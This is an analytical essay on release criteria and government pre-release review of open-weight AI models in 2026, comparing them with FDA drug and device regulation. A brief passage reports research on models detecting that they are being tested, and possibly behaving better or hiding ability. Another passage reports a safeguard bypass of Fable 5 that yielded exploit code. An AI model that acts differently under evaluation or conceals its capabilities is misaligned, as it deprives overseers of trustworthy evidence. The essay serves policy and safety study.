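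Another difference is that a model may be able to detect that it is being tested, while a drug can't. In drug trials, the patients and doctors are the ones who know about the test, so researchers often hide from both who is getting the real treatment. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use, and that the difference is clearer in larger models. This doesn't prove that the difference affects the models' behavior. If it does, a model could behave better in a test than it would for the public, or hide some of its ability. Training a copy to score as high as possible, as OpenAI did, probably reduces the risk of hidden ability but can't rule it out.

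David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Drug trials can't prove safety either, but they can put an upper limit on how often a side effect occurs, because the people in the trial resemble the people who will later take the drug. Developers have no sample of future attackers to test, and one very good attacker may matter more than thousands of poor ones. A reassuring worst-case test therefore shows only that one team, with its own budget and methods, failed to make the model dangerous.

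That failure is stronger evidence if the team was skilled and had a reason to succeed. OpenAI's researchers had the company's best training methods, but their employer wanted to publish the model. The FDA deals with the same conflict of interest in drug companies by reviewing the trial plan and data itself. A developer without a regulator could hire a separate team to attack the model and pay it more for success. METR suggests that developers publish their risk thresholds in advance, or at least show them to outside reviewers before the tests begin. OpenAI could have done this for gpt-oss without helping attackers modify the model.

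## Setting the criteria for release

Release criteria are the conditions a model must meet before it moves to the next stage. A developer needs them to judge whether a test result is good enough to publish the model. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss were reassuring only because the company had already decided how much risk it would accept. Congress and the FDA set the criteria for drugs, but developers of open-weight models mostly set their own. They have at least five to choose from: a fixed limit on what the model can do, the risk it adds to that of existing models, the balance of its benefits and risks, the durability of its safeguards, and the time defenders have had to prepare.

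### A fixed limit on capability

The simplest criterion is that no published model may have a specified ability, such as giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The developer can write this limit down before testing starts, and outsiders can check whether the developer kept to it. The limit also stays the same when a careless rival publishes a more dangerous model.

Experts disagree about where to set the threshold for release. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports from 2025 on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies of Sciences concentrated on specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins, and found that these could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both agreed that an attacker would still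 need substantial expertise, but RAND's report gave much more reason to act early.

Regulators sometimes use how much computing went into training a model as a stand-in for how dangerous it is. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose systemic risk, and President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can work out this figure before training begins. But better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing, so Toh and Jain would use the figure only to set a minimum level of caution.

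A fixed limit also stays the same regardless of what people can already get. If ten downloadable models can write working cyberattacks, withholding an eleventh that is no better at it protects almost nobody and deprives potential users of any benefits it offers.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk avoids this problem by counting only the risk that a release adds. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had formed that this was the right way to evaluate the risks of openness. The added risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

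Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American developer applied this criterion to its Inkling models in 2026. The company asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and concluded that it probably would not, even with the refusals removed. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, would make an existing danger easier to exploit. This second question is useful because two models with the same test score can differ greatly in how many people can use them.

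How risky a release looks depends heavily on the baseline, which is whatever the developer compares the new model with. Existing open-weight models show what an attacker can already run without supervision. Closed models with their safeguards on show what an attacker can get from a host that is trying to prevent misuse. Closed models with their safeguards off are a poor baseline because the public can't use them that way, and almost any open-weight model looks modest beside them. A developer that wants to publish has an incentive to pick the baseline that makes its model look safest, so it should name the baseline before it sees the results.

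The baseline also changes as developers release new models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against "a moving target", using an internal framework with no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The next developer could then include those models in its baseline.

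OpenAI's safety rules also let it adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones, according to a clause quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. These conditions may slow a race to the bottom, but they still make OpenAI's standard depend on what a less careful competitor does.

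### How far open models trail closed ones

Measuring a baseline means giving old and new models the same tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for hacking. It matched each open model with the closed model it most resembled, then counted the months between their release dates.

The main test had 70 short tasks, in areas such as attacking websites, breaking codes and working out how a program functions. They ranged from tasks suited to people with a technical background but little security experience to tasks suited to specialists with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

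AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack it later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because of poor planning over long periods rather than a lack of hacking skill.

These results explain the gap of four to seven months and show how much the choice of baseline matters. GLM-5.2 added no new ability over closed models, since Opus 4.6 could already do as much, but it was the most capable model at hacking that anyone could download when AISI tested it.

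The number of months by which open models trail closed ones doesn't measure danger. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If they do so four months later, they will add far more risk than four months of ordinary progress would. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

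A release can also add risk by making an existing ability cheap, even if it adds no new ability. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. With $1,000, an attacker could therefore pay for 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,600 with V4-Pro.

### Medical devices and the problem of small steps

US law uses a similar comparison for medical devices. The maker of a moderate-risk device can usually get it cleared for sale by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, it must also be as safe and effective as the predicate and not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA reviewers can request clinical data only if they need it for the comparison.

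This saves firms from running a new trial for every slightly different catheter. But each cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) traces the predicates of WRDensity, AI software for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020. The chain goes back to 1991, where the FDA's records end, and includes devices that did not use AI at all. Each step may have looked small, but nobody had to compare the last device with the first. Critics call this "predicate creep".

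A manufacturer can also cite several predicates for one device. DePuy cited six for its ASR XL hip replacement, none of which had the implant's full combination of features. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

By Kim's count, 96% of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised (1,195 of 1,247) came through the equivalence route. Kim argues that this route suits AI especially badly because two models with the same design and training data can perform differently. AI developers avoid part of this problem when they run the old and new models on the same dangerous tasks, because this compares what the models do instead of how they are built.

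The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases can substantially increase the total risk even if each one seems acceptable. Suppose the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1%, and developers accept any release that raises it by no more than a tenth of its current level. If each release raises it by the full tenth, the chance is 2.6% after ten releases and almost 11% after 25, although every release met the criterion.

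This creep is harder to correct for weights than for devices. A manufacturer can recall a bad implant, but a dangerous model stays available, and the next developer can point out that people already have it.

One remedy is to use a fixed baseline. Developers could, for example, compare every new model with what people could do using the open-weight models of January 2026, and set a limit on the total increase since then. They could still use marginal risk to judge how much a particular release matters. No developer could enforce such a limit alone, because its rivals' releases would also count toward it. Tse and colleagues recommend a weaker check, in which developers periodically review whether the accumulated growth in capability calls for a different threshold.

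### Weighing benefits against risks

Marginal risk does not account for the benefits of a release. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects, and a developer can do the same for a model. The comparison is harder for weights because the people who benefit are often not the people at risk. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the patients it might help, but a model may help a hospital in one country and also help a criminal attack a hospital in another.

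The developer's interests can distort the comparison too. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a private developer as counting all its profit but only a share of the harm. The developer also has little reason to count benefits it can't charge for. A release that is good for the developer can therefore be bad for society, or the reverse.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that publishing a model has a benefit to society of 100 but carries a 5% chance of a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 50, so the expected net benefit of publishing now is 100 − 50 = 50.

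The developer could instead run a test first. The test catches 60% of dangerous models but wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. It also delays publication, at a cost of 16 for each model that the developer goes on to publish. In 1,000 such cases:

- 50 models are dangerous. The test blocks 30 of them and lets 20 through.
- 950 models are safe. The test blocks 95 of them and lets 855 through.
- The developer publishes 875 models, each worth 100 − 16 = 84, for a total of 73,500.
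- The 20 dangerous models cause losses of 1,000 each, or 20,000 altogether.

That leaves 53,500, or 53.5 per model, so testing first is slightly better than publishing now.

Now suppose attackers could have done 70% of the damage with existing models, so this release causes only 30% of the loss, or 300 instead of 1,000. Existing models may also supply 70% of the benefit. If so, the benefit and the loss from delay also fall to 30%, and testing first is still the better choice. Reducing only the loss from attacks would make the test seem no longer worthwhile, because that compares the added risk with the whole benefit.

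| What the developer counts | Publish now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| The whole loss and the whole benefit | 50 | 53.5 |
| 30% of the loss, but the whole benefit and delay cost | 85 | 67.5 |
| 30% of the loss, the benefit and the delay cost | 15 | 16.05 |

A developer that counts only marginal risk should therefore count only marginal benefit. The share of a model's risk that is new needn't equal the share of its benefit that is new. For example, a model that adds little to existing hacking ability may be the first to work well in a neglected language, in which case most of its benefit is new.

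The decision also depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely. When the whole loss and benefit are counted, testing first is better only if the chance of the loss is above about 4.4%. At 4%, publishing now is worth 60 and testing first is worth 57.9, and no current method can distinguish a 4% chance from a 5% one. The example understates the value of testing, however, because it treats a wrongly blocked model as worthless. In practice the developer could improve the test, try again and publish later, but it could not take back a dangerous model.

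### Safeguards that last

A developer could also release a capable model only if the safeguards in its weights withstand attack. People would then get a useful model without its most dangerous abilities. Few existing safeguards would meet this condition, and Thinking Machines does not count refusals as a durable safeguard for open weights.

Thinking Machines is more hopeful about keeping some dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Much of biology rests on specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions work. A model learns these from particular documents, so leaving those documents out of the training data might do little damage to its other abilities. But Thinking Machines acknowledges that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge.

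Tse and colleagues warn that tests of safeguards can make the safeguards look more durable than they are. They want developers to report a wider uncertainty range for the remaining risk of an open-weight release than for that of a hosted one. A developer that reports only its best estimate would hide this extra uncertainty.

Safeguards that a skilled attacker can remove still have some value. Commey assumes they can deter casual attackers, and suggests measuring this effect separately from the trouble they cause legitimate users. The developer can then count the deterrence as a small reduction in the chance of a loss, but should still consider what the model can do without the safeguards.

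### Time for defenders to prepare

Waiting can make a model less dangerous to publish if defenders use the time well. AISI sees the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A four-month gap is about as long as the 120 days that Google's Project Zero normally allows for writing and installing a fix. Defenders who start late, or have no access to the closed models, may not finish in that time.

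Withholding weights gives defenders extra time only if attackers can't get something equivalent elsewhere. According to Commey, sophisticated attackers may be able to steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Small defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often lack these options, and casual attackers have even fewer.

Commey's baseline case assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take about 1.43. If a group is equally likely to find a substitute in any month, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*a*), where *a* is its average wait. After one year, the chance is 39% for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders, so publishing the weights then would add more to defenders' abilities than to sophisticated attackers'. But casual attackers would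 almost certainly still have no substitute, so they would gain the most. Whether to withhold the weights therefore depends largely on how much harm casual attackers could do.

Giving defenders early access works only if they finish their repairs before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance of this is:

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*w*))

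Here *w* is the head start in years, *m* is 1 divided by the average time defenders need, and *s* is 1 divided by the average time attackers need. Suppose defenders need three months on average and attackers need 1.05 years.

| Head start before publication | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 14% |
| 90 days | 57% |
| 6 months | 74% |
| Weights never published | 81% |

Going from two weeks to 90 days helps far more than going from 90 days to six months. Even a developer that never publishes can't guarantee success, because attackers may find a substitute first. The true chances of success would be lower, since the formula leaves out repairs that don't work and leaks by the defenders.

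There is no agreed way to measure when defenders are ready. Thinking Machines lists this as an open question, along with what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. For hacking, a developer could start by counting the unpatched critical flaws in an agreed list of software. An equivalent count for biological weapons would be much harder to define.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

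The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 combines most of these criteria. It asks developers to judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment (E):** where people use the model, for what, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source (T):** the attackers, mistakes and faults in the model that could lead to harm.
- **Enabling capability (C):** what the model can do without added safeguards, including after a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it.
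- **Societal resilience (R):** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the risk threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year if society becomes more resilient. The framework has no formula for the threshold, and Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate pass mark on each dimension. Without a formula, a developer can more easily reach the judgement it prefers.

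Publishing weights pushes E and T close to their worst values, because anyone can use the model anywhere. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The choice between two possible open releases then depends mainly on C, what attackers could make each model do, and R, how well society could cope.

The judgement puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, so the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the model has crossed a limit for a specific danger, such as biological weapons or hacking, and the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model.

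The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights, because a host's extra measures end when the weights are published. Something therefore has to change during the earlier stages before the developer moves on to an open download, or the same risk is only postponed. Defenders might repair vulnerable software, which raises R, or the developer might remove a dangerous ability, which lowers C.

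The framework also uses marginal risk to decide how much testing a model needs, with the best closed models as the baseline. But when closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model can fall well below them and still be far more dangerous than anything people could download before. A developer should also compare its model with the best existing open-weight models, and base the amount of testing on whichever comparison is more worrying.

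### Tiers of access

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, also proposes making access depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank and other medical databases restrict access to trusted users. Others could work with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that withholds the raw weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should not release the model.

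Toh and Jain name their three tiers after what people use the models for: learning, exploration and frontier work. They score a model on its general capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. They place the model in the highest tier that any of these scores indicates. A developer therefore can't avoid the frontier tier by describing a powerful hacking model as a teaching tool. Toh and Jain also want a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a model.

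| | Concordia AI and Z.ai | *Beyond the Binary* | Toh and Jain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Least restricted** | Green: open download | Open download | Learning: open download |
| **In between** | Yellow: staged, gated or hosted access | Download for verified researchers, or a sandbox without the weights | Exploration: open or gated weights, with stricter checks on users as capability rises |
| **Most restricted** | Red: release suspended | No release | Frontier: hosted or other controlled access for vetted organisations, with no public download |
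| **Who decides** | The developer | The developer, using standards from bodies such as AI safety institutes | Preferably an independent body |

Toh and Jain's proposal is the strictest about frontier weights. It would rule out public download of any model in the top tier, regardless of the safety evidence. They acknowledge that this concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that developers in some countries would publish anyway. Some of their scores also mean less once a model is public, because a user can ignore the model's declared purpose, or raise the autonomy of a simple model by connecting it to software that lets it act for hours without supervision. The capability score should therefore count most in decisions about releasing weights, as C does in the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework.

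The proposal in *Beyond the Binary* is more flexible, but its middle tier includes a controlled download, and the weights could leak as LLaMA's did. The sandbox is safer but costs more to run, and Özcan and colleagues expect developers committed to openness to help pay for it.

The three proposals could lead to different decisions about a model like GLM-5.3. Its hacking ability would probably put it in Toh and Jain's frontier tier, so the weights would stay private. Under *Beyond the Binary*, verified researchers might get the weights, or everyone might have to use a sandbox. Z.ai actually published the weights after about two weeks, and Tse and colleagues cite this release as an example of choosing the right channel for each stage. They do not say which zone the model was in, so readers can't tell whether Z.ai considered it green from the start or thought that two weeks of work by its security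 partners had moved it out of yellow.

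## Government review of models before release

Developers of open-weight models mostly judge their own releases, but in 2026 governments began to review some models too. Their involvement ranged from voluntary tests to an order that shut down a service.

Companies can plan for an approval regime because the law bars a product until a regulator approves it, they know what evidence to supply, the standard is public, and they can appeal a refusal. If the FDA refuses to approve a drug, for example, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

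### The US executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump created a voluntary review in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns hacking ability and has three steps:

1. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides this using a classified test.
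2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than a month. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Trump declined to sign that draft because of concerns about stifling innovation, and the shorter period was the only substantive change in the version he signed less than two weeks later. Thirty days can be enough for an evaluation, since CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days. But it is only a third of the time that Google's Project Zero normally gives software makers to fix a flaw.

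Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. However, the order's section on frontier models states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. This wording covers both weights and hosted services, but it limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

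The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that officials might use the early-access period to extract concessions from developers, and that a classified threshold lets officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to selected defenders in Project Glasswing.

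On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

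US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a business might therefore need to restrict which of its staff could use a controlled model, including through internal tools that automatically send it requests.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

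Anthropic says the bypass technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk, because anyone could already get the same help from a model that no government could switch off. But Anthropic wanted its product restored, and its comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it does not show what the technique could have gotten Fable 5 to do on harder targets.

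On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

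*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes a letter of 30 June from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed, among other commitments, to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Because of that threat, Anthropic's participation in later reviews is not entirely voluntary.

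Earlier cooperation had not protected Anthropic. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AISI and others spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information, officials raised no objections when Anthropic announced its release plans. FDA approval gives a drug company more security than this lack of objections gave Anthropic, because the agency must normally offer a hearing before it withdraws approval. However, the health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard.

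In its statement on the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. But it argued that if every developer had to recall a model because of one narrow bypass, essentially all new frontier releases would stop.

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening and add a filter two weeks later only because it hosted the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the directive helped open-weight developers by showing foreign customers how suddenly they could lose access to American models. They point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and marketed it as a model any company could download and run on its own hardware. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, but the directive gave buyers a stronger reason to get their own copy.

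### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In a memo, he wrote that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during a preview. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had pushed for a phased release. Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to proceed unless more agencies agreed.

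OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with a small group of partners. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes a milder government role than Altman's memo does, stating that the company had told the government which partners were taking part, but not that officials had to approve each one. The restriction to these partners applied to all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Luna, the cheapest, although OpenAI had judged that even Sol, the strongest, was below its "Critical" threshold for hacking.

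OpenAI used the preview to check whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, while outside testers kept looking for ways around them. CAISI ran additional tests. The Commerce Department then approved the public launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI released all three versions on 9 July, so the preview lasted 13 days.

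Legally, OpenAI was responding to a request, but it would have been hard to refuse two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's model offline. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default because the process kept the best tools from developers and defenders who needed them.

Officials can approve the customers of a hosted model one at a time, because the host can block everyone else. They could also approve the recipients of a weights file, but any recipient could pass the file on, as happened with LLaMA. For an open download, the useful decision is whether to publish the weights at all.

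### The unpublished August framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary review. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House went through it with AI companies, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework.

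According to The Next Web, the tests and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not. The White House chose not to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unavailable. Outsiders know about it mainly through people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

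Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework. A covered model is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so a developer cannot rely on one agency's answer. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

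The framework excludes open models and explicitly avoids restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes the exemption to three anonymous people familiar with the policy. The exact wording could matter a great deal. For example, a model that a developer hosts for two weeks before publishing its weights is closed during that time. The reported definition does not settle whether that model is covered, so a US developer planning such a release should ask before setting a date.

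Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for the exclusion, one being that people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so reviewing it would achieve little. This is a good reason not to rely on a review of the safeguards, but it makes reviewing the model's underlying abilities more important. Such a review could keep the weights private only if it happened before publication. This is feasible, since the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

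The other suggested reason for the exemption is competition with China. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has said that the administration wants to build American open models that the rest of the world prefers. But the exemption helps Chinese developers too. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed more worried about a few closed-model companies dominating the market than about Chinese competition. Chinese developers would probably have skipped a voluntary American review anyway, because they have little reason to seek Washington's approval.

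Keeping the review framework secret puts small companies left out of the preview at a disadvantage, because they can't prepare for a threshold they haven't seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published. In The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argues that the country still has no predictable review process set out in law, and that a voluntary one for closed models concentrates the uncertainty on a handful of large companies.

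Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train on them and some might help attackers. But officials could still publish the kinds of ability they test, who makes the decision and how long it takes.

### Who carries out the American reviews

The NSA has a leading role under the framework. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA has staff who understand hacking and can handle secret information. It also attacks foreign computer systems, so it may have a conflict of interest when it learns about a new way to do so.

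The civilian evaluator is much weaker. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had published its assessment of GLM-5.3 as recently as September, but developers and the public can't be sure it will publish the next one.

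For comparison, the FDA spends roughly $7 billion a year, which also covers food, medical devices and much else. Drug companies must submit results from their own trials for the FDA to check, while CAISI often has to run the experiments itself.

The administration has since put more emphasis on companies checking themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX met officials and agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

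Meta and Nvidia publish model weights, so the accord involves some developers whose open models the August framework leaves out. But developers hire the auditors themselves, so the audits are not government review, and none of the December commitments requires an auditor's consent before publication. NSA review would become mandatory for covered models only under new legislation, such as the bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

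### EU duties for open-weight models

The EU's AI Act does not make developers wait for permission to release a general-purpose model, but it does apply to open weights. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Engineers often estimate this figure with a simple formula:

6 × weights used for each token × tokens in the training data

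Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, well over the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, on which the R1 model was built, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of the threshold. A very capable open-weight model can therefore fall outside the presumption if it uses only a small share of its weights for each token. The European Commission can still designate such a model based on its abilities, number of users and other factors.

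A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, which may be before training ends. It can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must:

- test the model, including by simulating attacks on it
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
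- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers.

Developers still have these duties if they publish the weights. The AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission does not count a licence as free and open-source if it limits use to research or bars large companies. The Act also applies to developers outside the EU who place a model on its market, and those covered by the systemic-risk rules must appoint a representative in the EU.

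Companies can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code prepares a report for each systemic-risk model, describing the tests and the remaining risks and explaining why those risks are acceptable. The Commission's AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model is released, but the release does not need the office's approval. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and has to show compliance in some other way.

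The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through an API or by inspecting its source code, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic concern escaped agents, not the release of weights.

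A company with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million, which is enough to influence its decision before publication. The threat of a fine probably deters a foreign developer less if it gives its weights away and has no assets or customers in Europe. In either case, the Commission normally acts on a breach only after the release.

### China's security assessment and filing

China comes closer to requiring approval, but for services rather than weights. Its 2023 interim measures apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. Regulators interpret this category broadly. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had completed this filing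 by the end of 2025. Products must display their filing numbers, and the agency can fine or suspend providers that break the rules.

"Filing" sounds like a formality, but regulators can ask for changes, test the service themselves and decline to register it. Official technical requirements from 2024 tell companies what to test. They include these pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Result required |
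|---|---|---|
| Answers across the listed safety risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The third test is worth copying in other regimes, because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse almost everything. But the listed risks are mostly about content, such as political subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The tests also measure refusals only in the version the company supplies, and people who download the weights can remove the refusals.

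The text of the 2023 measures does not appear to cover publishing weights alone. The measures define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, including through an API, and exclude development of technology that is not offered to the public in China. A developer such as Z.ai needs a filing for a public chatbot in China, but the filing is not a permit to put the weights on Hugging Face.

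The measures can still influence what developers publish. A Chinese company that builds a public service on someone else's weights is responsible for that service. Under the 2024 requirements, such companies also had to use a base model that had already completed its filing. An open-weight model that had not completed a filing would therefore be less useful to Chinese businesses, even if publishing it was legal.

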